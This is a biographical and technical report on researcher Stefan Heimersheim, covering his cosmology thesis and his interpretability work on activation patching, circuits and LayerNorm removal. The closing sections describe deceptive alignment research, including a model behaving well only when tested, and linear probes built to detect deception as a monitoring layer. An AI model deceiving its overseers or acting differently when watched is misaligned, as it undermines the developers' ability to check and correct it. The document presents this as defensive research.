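# Stefan Heimersheim: from cosmology at Cambridge to AI interpretability research

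## Cosmology at Cambridge, 2019–2024, and the field he moved into

Stefan Heimersheim is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out what it computes. He began a doctorate in cosmology at the University of Cambridge in September 2019 and completed his thesis in January 2024. In 2022 and 2023 he moved towards AI safety through MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers in that field with mentors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists him at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in January 2025. He later worked at FAR.AI, another AI safety research organisation, until February 2026. FAR.AI's page on him, *Stefan Heimersheim*, now gives his employer as Google DeepMind. In November 2026, his profile on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as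 StefanHex, named only his former employers, FAR.AI and Apollo Research, so this report relies on FAR.AI alone for the Google DeepMind post.

### The doctorate and its subject

Heimersheim did his doctorate at Cambridge's Institute of Astronomy under Anastasia Fialkov, a cosmologist who simulates the era of the first stars and galaxies. According to the public funder UKRI's record of the studentship, *The First Billion Years*, he originally planned to combine established methods of cosmology with new observations of hydrogen in the early universe, and perhaps to learn something about dark matter. His thesis, *Constraining reionization*, covers three projects: a forecast for fast radio bursts, a reanalysis of a disputed radio signal, and a set of limits on what early galaxies could have been like.

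Reionization was the last great change in the gas between galaxies. A few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang, the universe had cooled enough for protons and electrons to combine into neutral hydrogen. Light released then still reaches us as the cosmic microwave background (CMB). Some tens of millions of years later the first stars formed, and over the next several hundred million years radiation from early galaxies knocked the electrons off the hydrogen atoms again, until almost all of the gas was ionized. Cosmologists date these events by redshift, written z. Light from redshift z arrives with its wavelength stretched by a factor of 1 + z, so a larger redshift means an earlier time. Reionization was over by about redshift 5, but when it began and how fast it went are much less certain.

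Astronomers can find out by looking for the neutral hydrogen itself. The proton and the electron in a hydrogen atom each have a spin, and when one flips relative to the other, the atom emits or absorbs radio waves 21 centimetres long, at 1,420.4 MHz. A single atom does this so rarely that only huge amounts of gas produce a detectable effect. The expansion of the universe lowers the frequency to 1,420.4/(1 + z) MHz, where z is the redshift, so astronomers can date the signal from its frequency. Hydrogen at redshift 17 appears near 79 MHz, just below the FM radio band. In his plan, Heimersheim compared the CMB to a flashlight shining through the gas. Hydrogen with a spin temperature (the temperature that describes how its spins are distributed) below that of the background absorbs some of the light and leaves a dip in the spectrum, while warmer hydrogen adds to the light. Ionised hydrogen does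 neither, so the signal fades as reionization proceeds.

### Reionization from fast radio bursts

The first project used the opposite tracer, the free electrons that reionization left behind. Fast radio bursts are flashes of radio waves from other galaxies, typically about a millisecond long, and their origin is still uncertain. *What it Takes to Measure Reionization with Fast Radio Bursts* (Heimersheim, Sartorio et al., 2021) examines how much these bursts could reveal about reionization if telescopes detected distant enough ones. Heimersheim's co-authors were Nina Sartorio and Fialkov at Cambridge and Duncan Lorimer of West Virginia University, who reported the first burst in 2007.

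Free electrons slow down low radio frequencies more than high ones, so a burst that left its source as a single flash arrives as a downward sweep. The size of the effect depends on the dispersion measure (DM), which is the density of free electrons added up along the line of sight, in units of parsecs per cubic centimetre (pc cm⁻³; a parsec is 3.26 light years). The delay in milliseconds is

t = 4.15 × DM / ν²

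with the frequency ν in gigahertz. Take a dispersion measure of 5,000 pc cm⁻³, which is about what a burst from beyond redshift 5 should have. At 1.4 GHz the delay is 4.15 × 5,000 / 1.96, or roughly 10,600 milliseconds: the burst arrives 10.6 seconds later than it would have through empty space. A telescope cannot observe the undelayed flash for comparison, but it can time the sweep across its own band, and from 1.6 down to 1.2 GHz that takes 6.3 seconds. For a flash measured in milliseconds this is an enormous effect, and the error in reading off the DM is correspondingly small.

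For a burst at redshift z, the gas between the galaxies contributes on average

DM(z) = ∫₀ᶻ c nₑ(z′) / [H(z′) (1 + z′)²] dz′

where c is the speed of light, nₑ the mean density of free electrons and H the expansion rate of the universe. One factor of 1 + z′ comes from converting redshift into distance. The other is a net effect: gas at redshift z′ met the wave at a higher frequency, which cuts the delay by (1 + z′)², and the expansion has since stretched that delay by 1 + z′. Reionization enters through nₑ, which is proportional to the ionised fraction of the hydrogen, xᵢ. Where the gas is still neutral there are hardly any free electrons, and extra distance adds no extra delay. A plot of DM against redshift therefore climbs through the ionised era and levels off in the neutral one, and the way it levels off traces the whole history xᵢ(z).

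The same history determines the optical depth τ of the CMB, which measures how much of its light has scattered off free electrons on the way here. In the study's simulated universe, where the true τ is 0.057, about one photon in eighteen has scattered. A more precise value of τ would also help cosmologists measure the strength of the primordial density fluctuations, which is hard to separate from τ in CMB data, and the mass of the neutrino.

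Reconstructing the history of reionization from a few hundred noisy bursts requires a way to describe the curve xᵢ(z). The usual choice was a smooth step, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), with one parameter for its redshift and one for its width. Heimersheim and his co-authors instead used FlexKnot, a free-form method that Millea and Bouchet had applied to reionization in 2018. It draws the curve as straight lines between movable points, or knots, each with its own redshift and ionised fraction. The first knot must be fully ionised and the last fully neutral, the ionised fraction can only grow with time, and reionization must happen between redshifts 30 and 5. Within these limits, the data determine the knots' positions.

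The number of knots is also free to vary, so a curve with enough of them might fit anything, including noise. The Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over every curve that a model allows, guards against this. A model with many superfluous knots scores low because it allows many curves that fit badly. *Fast Radio Bursts, and where to find them* (Heimersheim, 2022), a set of slides for a Paris journal club, gives an example in which the start and end knots alone scored 0.4, adding two more knots raised the score to 1, and adding nine instead lowered it to 0.01. The final answer averages over all the models, weighted by these scores.

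No bursts from the right era had been observed, so the team simulated samples of 100 and then 1,000 bursts between redshifts 5 and 15. They distributed the bursts in proportion to the star formation rate, which put 85% of them below redshift 8 and only 3% above 10. They computed each DM from a published simulation of reionization and added realistic errors: 10% on the redshift, an allowance for electrons in the Milky Way and in the burst's own galaxy, and a scatter for the uneven gas in between. That last error is the largest, at about 9% of the DM at redshift 5. The team did not give the fitting procedure the reionization history used to generate the data.

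The tanh curve underestimated τ on these data, giving 0.0494 from 100 bursts and 0.0514 from 1,000, against a true value of 0.057. Adding bursts narrowed the error bars but did not remove the bias, so the small sample excluded the true value at more than 95% confidence and the large one at more than 99.7%. The simulated history had a long early tail (from 10% ionised at redshift 10.4 to 50% at 7.3) and then a quick finish (90% by 5.95), which a symmetrical step cannot follow. FlexKnot, on the same bursts, stayed consistent with the true value at 68% confidence. The team also repeated the exercise on two further random data sets. Across the three runs, the true value fell inside the 68% interval for 18 of 24 quantities and inside the 95% interval for all of them, about as often as expected if the error bars were accurate.

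The precision that the study forecasts, at 68% confidence, is as follows.

| Quantity | 100 bursts | 1,000 bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Optical depth τ | 11% | 9% |
| Start of reionization (10% ionised) | 11% | 12% |
| Midpoint (50% ionised) | 4% | 3% |
| End (90% ionised) | 7% | 5% |

For comparison, the Planck satellite's CMB measurement gives τ to about 13%, and Planck combined with quasar observations gives the midpoint to about 12%. A burst survey would therefore improve the midpoint estimate greatly and the τ estimate modestly. Ten times as many bursts hardly help with the start of reionization, because so few of them come from that early. The scarcity of early bursts also makes the error on τ lopsided, at +14% and −7% for 100 bursts, so the lower limit on τ would be firmer than the upper limit. The upper limit also relies on an existing CMB limit on ionization before redshift 15. Without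 that CMB limit, the upper 95% error for 100 bursts nearly doubles, from 0.019 to 0.036.

All of this is a forecast, and it assumes that astronomers can find bursts beyond redshift 5 and localise them, meaning match each one to a galaxy whose redshift they can measure. They are a long way from that. Caleb, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *A fast radio burst from the first 3 billion years*, reported a burst at redshift 2.148. It doubled the reach of localised bursts, and astronomers needed the James Webb Space Telescope to identify its host galaxy. *James Webb Space Telescope helps detect the most distant Fast Radio Burst* (Lea, 2026) still described it as the most distant ever in October 2026. China's FAST telescope could in principle detect bursts out to redshift 10, but according to Caleb and colleagues it cannot fix their positions well enough, and nobody knows whether bursts occur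 that early. Their burst is mildly encouraging on this last point, because it came from a small, young galaxy that was actively forming stars, as expected if bursts follow star formation, which the forecast assumed.

### The EDGES signal and the HERA limits

The second project applied the same caution about assumed curves to real data. In 2018 the team behind EDGES, a radio antenna in Western Australia, reported a dip in the average radio spectrum of the sky, centred on 78 MHz and about 0.5 kelvin deep. If the dip came from hydrogen, it was the first direct trace of the first stars. But it was more than twice as deep as the strongest standard predictions and had a strange flat bottom. The team also had to separate it from foreground emission, mostly from our own galaxy, that was some ten thousand times brighter.

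Every earlier analysis had either prescribed the shape of the dip or taken it from simulations. Heimersheim, Rønneberg and colleagues (2023), in *FlexKnot and Gaussian Process for 21 cm global signal analysis*, did neither. Two of his co-authors, Leiv Rønneberg and Filippo Pagani, were statisticians from Cambridge's MRC Biostatistics Unit, and the others were Henry Linton and Fialkov. They first isolated the part of the measured spectrum that no adjustment of the foreground could reproduce and fitted it with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical tool for smooth curves of unknown form. The flat-bottomed dip differed from this fit by more than three standard deviations at several frequencies. They then used FlexKnot to look for the simplest complete signals that explain the data.

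FlexKnot recovered a known dip from synthetic data. On the EDGES data, it returned four families of curves. The largest, with about 61% of the probability, oscillates and has its trough near 85 MHz. Another (14%) is similar but has an additional trough near 55 MHz, and the smallest (2.8%) is roughly the largest turned upside down. Only the remaining family, at about 23%, resembles the reported absorption, with a shallower trough at 78 MHz. The percentages deserve little weight, since the sorting was rough and they shift with the prior assumptions, but the shapes themselves are robust. The method cannot distinguish a cosmic signal from an instrumental one, and it still relies on an assumed formula for the foreground.

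*Toward a Complete Interpretation of Global 21 cm Absorption Signals* (2026) notes that EDGES remains the only reported detection. The rival experiment SARAS rules it out at 95.3% confidence, according to *Impact of numerical stability in Bayesian noise wave calibration* (2026). In *The EDGES analysis pipeline*, Murray, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) reproduced the 2018 spectrum to within a few thousandths of a kelvin with new software. This supports the original data processing but does not establish what caused the dip.

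For the third project, Heimersheim turned to HERA, an array of radio dishes that looks for variations in the 21 cm signal across the sky. It has not detected any, which sets an upper limit on their strength. In his talk *Constraining Reionization with the HERA 21cm power spectrum observations*, Heimersheim called HERA's limits the strongest at redshift 8. Abdurashidova, Aguirre and colleagues (2021), in *HERA Phase I Limits on the Cosmic 21-cm Signal*, worked out what the first limits imply for astrophysics and cosmology. Heimersheim analysed two HERA data releases in his thesis. He derived a likelihood function, the formula for how probable the measurements are under a given model of the early universe. The simulations were too slow to run for every candidate model, so he trained a neural network as an emulator to predict their output.

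His main finding was that early galaxies cannot have combined weak X-ray emission with strong radio emission, though either is possible on its own. X-rays heat the gas, so weak X-ray emission leaves it cold, while strong radio emission brightens the background behind it. Cold gas absorbs heavily against a bright background, which would have produced a signal above HERA's limits.

### Transformers and the vocabulary of interpretability

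Mechanistic interpretability tries to read a language model's workings directly. Unlike an emulator, which a physicist can check against the simulation it replaces, a language model has no original to compare it with. Researchers usually study transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while processing an input. The residual stream is the running vector, one per token, that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads copy information between token positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, using simple non-linear units called neurons. Before a layer reads the stream, LayerNorm rescales the activations to a standard size.

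A feature is a concept or unit of computation that the network uses. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Superposition means storing more features than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. Heimersheim distinguishes superposition from computation in superposition, in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons. A network that stores features in superposition is not necessarily able to compute with them in this way.

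The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that these directions are the model's own features. Heimersheim points out that this works only if sparse combinations of features are the best way to compress the activations.

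## The move into AI safety through MATS, 2022–2023

Heimersheim joined the winter 2022 cohort of MATS while he was still a doctoral student. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the programme, which was then called SERI MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars). According to the organisers' announcement, *SERI MATS Program*, scholars would train part-time online for six weeks from November 2022, and selected scholars would then do two months of full-time research in Berkeley, California. The cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*. One fellow, Marius Hobbhahn, went on to found Apollo Research, where Heimersheim later worked. Heimersheim's mentor was Neel Nanda, who now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

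It is unclear why Heimersheim changed fields. He gives no reason on his LessWrong profile, and his profiles on FAR.AI and the staff directory The Org don't include one either. The Org also lists an undated post as events officer at the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative.

### Circuits and activation patching

Under Nanda, he studied circuits, which are small sets of model components that account for a particular behaviour by an algorithm people can understand. To find circuits, researchers often use activation patching, in which they save an activation while the model processes one input, then insert it into a run on another input. If the output changes, the activation carried information that differs between the two inputs.

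By January 2023 Heimersheim had written a tutorial on the method, *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its main example uses GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI. Given the clean prompt, "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", the model predicts "Hart". The corrupted prompt changes the surname to "Carroll". Heimersheim ran the corrupted prompt, saved the residual stream at the surname just past the middle of the model, and inserted it at the same place in the clean run. The model now predicted "Carroll", so at that depth it was still relying on the surname's own position. He then repeated the swap for every layer and token, and found that information about the surname moves to the last token, where the model makes its prediction, mostly around layer 10.

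He measured the effect of each swap with the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Here the logit difference is the score for "Hart" minus the score for "Carroll", and it shows partial changes too small to flip the answer.

### The docstring circuit

In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (2023), Heimersheim and Jett Janiak applied patching to a much smaller model. It has four layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, and was trained on ordinary text and Python code. They searched the code for predictions that this model made much better than a similar three-layer one. The clearest case was the docstring, a description that programmers write inside a function. In one common style, it lists the function's arguments in order, each on a line that starts with ":param".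 If a function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, and the docstring has already covered load and size, then files should follow the next ":param". The model predicted the correct argument about 75% of the time.

The model could do the task in several ways. It could look up the docstring's most recent argument, `size`, in the function's definition and predict the name that follows it there. It could also count lines and predict the third name, or rule out the names that the docstring has already used. Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to study only the look-up method, so they added extra names to the definition, which made the other two methods give wrong answers. The model's accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing.

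They then made three kinds of corrupted prompt by replacing argument names with random words. In the example, the first kind replaced files in the definition, the second replaced load and size in the definition, and the third replaced load and size in the docstring. Patching from each kind into clean runs let them follow each piece of information through the model. The labels below give a head's layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so head 3.6 is in the last layer.

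1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies the name size to the comma after it. One layer later, head 2.0 copies it from the comma to the position of files, which now holds both its own name and the name before it.
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 copies size to the final ":param". It finds the name by looking for a word that directly follows an earlier ":param", and it probably relies on head 0.2 to mark such words.
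3. At the final ":param", heads 3.0 and 3.6 use size as a search term. They find the position that holds the matching name, which is that of files, and copy files into the prediction.

The evidence for head 0.2 is the weakest, because none of the three corruptions changed ":param" and the main patching experiments could not reveal the head. Heimersheim and Janiak identified it by running a quick extra experiment and looking at where it attends.

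This didn't explain why head 1.4 attends more to size than to load, since load also follows a ":param". The cause seems to be head 0.4, which spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. Each token's share gets smaller further into the text, so the shares indicate position. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names, that preference changed. Swapping the model's ordinary position signals had little effect.

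As a final check, they kept eight heads (the six above and two helpers, 0.5 and 1.2) and replaced the output of every other head with its corrupted value. The eight heads scored 42%, and Heimersheim and Janiak concluded that the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. The exact share depends on the comparison. The circuit has about 64% of the full model's advantage over guessing, but only 45% of the advantage the model had after they removed heads 0.0 and 2.2, which raised its score to 72%. Adding three more heads to the circuit raised its score to 58%, though what those heads do remained largely unexplained.

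Head 1.4 does different jobs in the definition and the docstring, and it has other roles too. In a follow-up from November 2023, MATS researchers under Nanda and Lee Sharkey examined the head on 5,000 prompts from the training data. It most often attended to the last few tokens, but many of its attention patterns fitted none of their categories. They also disabled the head at the relevant token in three tasks. Accuracy fell from 93% to 25% on a task of repeating an earlier sequence, from 100% to 4% on one involving code indentation, and from 100% to 80% on one where the head attends to the previous token. Researchers often name a head after its behaviour on one narrow task, but any such name would be misleading for this head.

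### Automating the search

Finding a circuit by hand takes many rounds of patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) that automates this step. Heimersheim was one of the five authors, with a Cambridge affiliation, but the paper does not state what each author contributed. The first author, Arthur Conmy, was also one of Nanda's MATS scholars, according to Nanda's *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*.

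ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. The algorithm starts at the model's output and works backwards, testing each connection in turn by replacing what passes through it with the value from a corrupted prompt. It removes the connection for good if

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

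where G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph so far, H′ is H without the connection under test, and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they differ. A connection therefore survives only if removing it pushes the predictions noticeably further from the full model's. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

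The team tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found by hand. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, all of them in the known circuit, and recovered all five types of component. In another task, the model works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. One run on this task took eight minutes and found nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the known circuit.

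The tests of ACDC also included the docstring circuit. Keeping 34 of the model's 1,377 connections, ACDC recovered heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. It also showed where head 1.0 fits in, which Heimersheim and Janiak had not worked out. It omitted heads 0.2 and 0.4, which contribute the same on the clean and corrupted prompts.

Conmy and colleagues also tested the hand-drawn route connection by connection, which Heimersheim and Janiak had lacked the software to do. With only the route's 37 connections, the average logit difference was −1.6, meaning that a wrong name scored above the right one on average. The full model's was +0.48. ACDC's circuit of similar size did no better, at −1.7, while a larger one with 258 connections reached +0.58. The hand-drawn route may well be the main path for the information, but the model needs many other connections to get the answer right.

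ACDC has several weaknesses. It tends to miss negative heads, which make the model worse at the task. A very low threshold recovered some of them, along with many heads that nobody had documented. When either of two components is enough for the task, ACDC removes the first and keeps only the second. Its results also depend heavily on the settings. On two toy models built to run a known program, ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations but found the exact circuit when it replaced activations with zeros. On the docstring task, zeros gave far worse results than corrupted activations. This is a serious problem in practice, because a researcher exploring an unknown circuit has no known answer to check the settings against.

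*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses ACDC as its example of automated circuit discovery, but newer methods are faster and work at larger scale. They use gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. Wes Gurnee, another of Nanda's scholars in the 2022 cohort, now develops ways to extract circuits from frontier models at Anthropic, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*. *Weight Patching* (2026) extends patching from activations to a model's weights to find where a capability originates as well as where it takes effect.

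Hopes of explaining whole models this way have faded somewhat. According to his MATS page, Neel Nanda has been more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability since mid-2024 and more interested in practical uses. Heimersheim expects full circuit analysis to get gradually worse as models grow, and he now thinks it may be easier to list a model's active features than to understand its circuits.

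### Growth in the residual stream

During MATS, Heimersheim also noticed that the residual stream in GPT-2 small grows from layer to layer, regardless of the task. Alex Turner, another mentor in the cohort, independently saw the same thing in GPT-2 XL, and the two published their findings together in 2023. In GPT-2 XL, the length of the residual stream vector grows by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold over the model's 48 layers. The growth is steadiest between layers 5 and 41, and the first token of a text behaves differently.

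Their explanation starts from LayerNorm, which Heimersheim later removed from GPT-2 at Apollo Research. To delete information that an earlier layer wrote, a layer would have to add the exact opposite vector. But LayerNorm has rescaled the layer's input, so the layer cannot easily compute how large that vector should be. It is easier to write new information at a slightly larger scale than the old. If every layer writes at a scale about 4.5% larger than the one before, old information fades in relative terms without being deleted.

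Heimersheim and Turner had better evidence for how the growth happens than for why. Features might simply accumulate in the stream and make each layer's output larger, or training might have built the growth into the weights. Their tests favoured the second explanation. The attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the pair fed random vectors of a fixed size into the MLP layers, the outputs also grew at the expected rate between layers 30 and 43, but they were much larger than in normal use, and the individual MLP weights did not show the expected growth. The pair called their account of why a model would learn this a guess. The residual stream shrinks in some models from the research group EleutherAI, so at least some models can cancel old information after all.

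### Mistakes in activation patching

In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda set out what they had learned from using the method. The guide relies mostly on hypothetical circuits and practical experience, and contains few new measurements.

Much of it concerns the direction of patching. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the model needs the originals. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the right answer. Suppose a model needs two components, A and B, to get an answer right. Noising either one breaks the answer, so the researcher finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, and the researcher may wrongly dismiss A. If either component is enough on its own, noising A alone has no effect, but denoising finds both. Heimersheim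 had already made this argument in a reply to a reader of the docstring post, for which he and Janiak ran nearly every experiment in both directions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had tested only denoising and left the comparison to later work.

Some later work has followed the advice. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during AI training, cites Heimersheim on patching and offers both directions. But *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, still says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere. That conclusion is false in the case where the model needs both A and B.

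A successful denoising patch can also mislead. In one of the guide's invented circuits, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean value already reflects the head's output, so a researcher who stopped there would miss the head.

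The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what patching can find. Comparing a sentence about Angela Merkel's country with one about Joe Biden's will reveal components that respond to the leader's name, but will miss those that represent that the answer should be a country, since this is true of both sentences. Small changes in wording can matter too. Heimersheim and Janiak once replaced "param" with "arg" in the docstring task and were confused by the result until they realised that the model treats "param" specially.

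Some models also have backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the original head looked less than a third as important as it was.

In the guide, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference as a measure of success. Probabilities can mislead because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy can attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to flip the answer. The logit difference can mislead too, because a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's score and look like an improvement. They therefore recommend checking the scores of the individual answers and comparing several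 measures.

They had no solution for negative heads. If a researcher finds half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones, the circuit can match the full model's score and look complete. KL divergence penalises departures from the full model's predictions in either direction, but it also penalises differences unrelated to the task.

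## The interpretability team at Apollo Research, up to 2025

Apollo Research started in London in 2023. It studies deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. Most of its work is evaluations, which test how a model behaves. Its founders also wanted to examine the insides of models, because a deceptive model might behave well whenever someone is testing it.

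Heimersheim joined no later than May 2024, though the exact date is uncertain. The 2023 recruitment post *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability* named Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun as the leaders of the interpretability work, with advice from co-founder Lee Sharkey. It advertised one to three more jobs on the team, starting that autumn. The AI Alignment Forum's page *Apollo Research (org)* credits Heimersheim, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Jake Mendel with co-writing the organisation's one-year update.

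In that update, Apollo Research (2024) said the team had kept its interpretability work private for the first six months because it feared that publishing would help others build more capable AI. Apollo said the loss of outside feedback had done more harm than expected, and it was still unsure whether the decision had been right.

The main project of that period also had mostly negative results. The team had given itself about nine months to develop a new theory of interpretability and a method to go with it. The theory concerned degeneracy, meaning that a network's parameters can often change in some directions without affecting its performance. The method, called the Local Interaction Basis, was meant to find features that matter to the network's computation and interact with few others. Heimersheim was one of its authors. Apollo concluded that the team had moved to large models before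 it understood the method on small ones.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Heimersheim's next project was much narrower. Working alone, Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed a component that had long frustrated interpretability researchers. LayerNorm applies this formula each time a layer reads the residual stream:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here x is the vector at one token, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its entries, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Researchers can absorb everything except the division by σ into the neighbouring layers. The division is difficult to handle because σ depends on the whole vector. If other components double the size of the stream, an unchanged attention head has half the effect.

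This makes models harder to analyze. Researchers want to measure how much each component raises the score of a possible next token, but the last LayerNorm rescales every contribution by an amount that depends on all the components. They also want to split a model into separate circuits, but LayerNorm links almost every component to every later one. It was also unknown whether the division itself had an important function. Many researchers treated σ as a constant and hoped this would not harm their analysis.

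Heimersheim made σ a constant in the model itself. His earlier work with Turner on the growth of the residual stream had shown that σ varies little from one text to another, except at the first token and at the marker that separates texts. Replacing every σ with its average at once damaged GPT-2 small beyond repair, so he replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each step to let it adapt.

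He first removed the LayerNorms in front of the MLP layers. In front of each attention layer, he removed LayerNorm separately for the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, and for the values, which carry the information it copies, because the value path was more fragile. He made 37 removals in total, ending with the final LayerNorm. The first token and the separator token used a separate, larger constant until the end, when he removed those exceptions too. The run used about 500 million tokens and took around two hours on one GPU.

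He measured the drop in performance using cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the token that comes next. On OpenWebText, the data used for the fine-tuning, his best model scored 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms. On The Pile, another text collection, the scores were 2.900 and 2.850. A gap of 0.05 means the model gives the right token about 5% less probability on average. Heimersheim estimated that this was like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. He wanted a capable language model that researchers could analyze more easily, and he did not expect companies to accept such a drop in performance in their products.

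Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to the whole GPT-2 family, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. Heimersheim coordinated the project and advised its four other authors. The original recipe did not work on the larger models, so the team added a penalty during training:

L = λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

where σ is the standard deviation at each token, σ̂ is its average over ordinary tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushed the model to keep σ nearly the same everywhere, so that a constant could replace it. The losses on OpenWebText were as follows.

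| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The modified GPT-2 XL's loss is therefore about 0.03 higher than the original's, and longer training did not close the gap. The modified model also failed badly on very few texts in The Pile, which raised its average loss on that dataset to 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). The failures disappeared when the team excluded texts containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

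Removing LayerNorm made one common technique exact. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component contributes to the scores of possible next tokens, by treating the final σ as fixed. The true direct effect of a component with output c is

[LN(r) − LN(r − c)] · W

where r is the final residual stream and W is the matrix that converts it into scores. Taking c away also changes σ, which the estimate ignores. In the original GPT-2 Small, the estimates for attention heads were wrong by 49% of the size of the true effect on average. Without LayerNorm the error was zero, as the algebra guarantees once σ is a constant.

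Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, a gradient-based shortcut for activation patching. Nanda had singled out LayerNorm as an especially awkward obstacle to the method. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates with the results of activation patching on 480 prompts in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. The errors were about as large without LayerNorm as with it, so other non-linear parts of the transformer probably cause them.

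The experiments also indicated that LayerNorm helps control a model's confidence. Earlier researchers had found "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer, which seemed to make a model more or less sure of its prediction by changing σ. Three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium affected the loss in the original model but had no effect after LayerNorm was removed. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling, which is fair as a statement about average loss. But simply freezing σ in the original GPT-2 stops it from working at all. The result shows that a model can learn to do without LayerNorm, and a circuit found in the altered model may differ from the one in the original.

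*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a smoother procedure that fades out the LayerNorms, an idea Heimersheim had tried only briefly. It reaches similar losses on all four GPT-2 models but keeps the final LayerNorm, which is a drawback for interpretability because direct logit attribution is exact only if that LayerNorm is removed too.

### Probes for deception

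Apollo also wanted to catch models deceiving people by examining their internal activations. Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn studied whether linear probes could do this, and ML Anthology's *Heimersheim, Stefan* lists their paper at ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe flags the text as deceptive. A lower threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest text.

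Developers can train a probe only on examples of deception they already have, so its value depends on whether it also works on other kinds. The team was particularly interested in realistic settings where a model acts as an agent. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) concluded from preliminary results that probes could be one layer of defence among several but were not reliable enough on their own.

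A probe can also work well without revealing how the model represents deception. Heimersheim has drawn attention to an earlier result about true and false statements that explains why. Suppose the activations for true statements differ from those for false ones by a shift in one direction, the truth direction. Suppose they also vary along a second direction, unrelated to truth but not perpendicular to the first. Logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, tilts the probe away from the truth direction to cancel the unrelated variation. Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one recovers the truth direction but gives a worse detector.

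Heimersheim has also argued for using probes more widely in monitoring. Developers may run a light check on all of a model's output and a more resource-intensive one on whatever looks suspicious. People tend to consider probes only for the first check, but Heimersheim thinks they can help with both.

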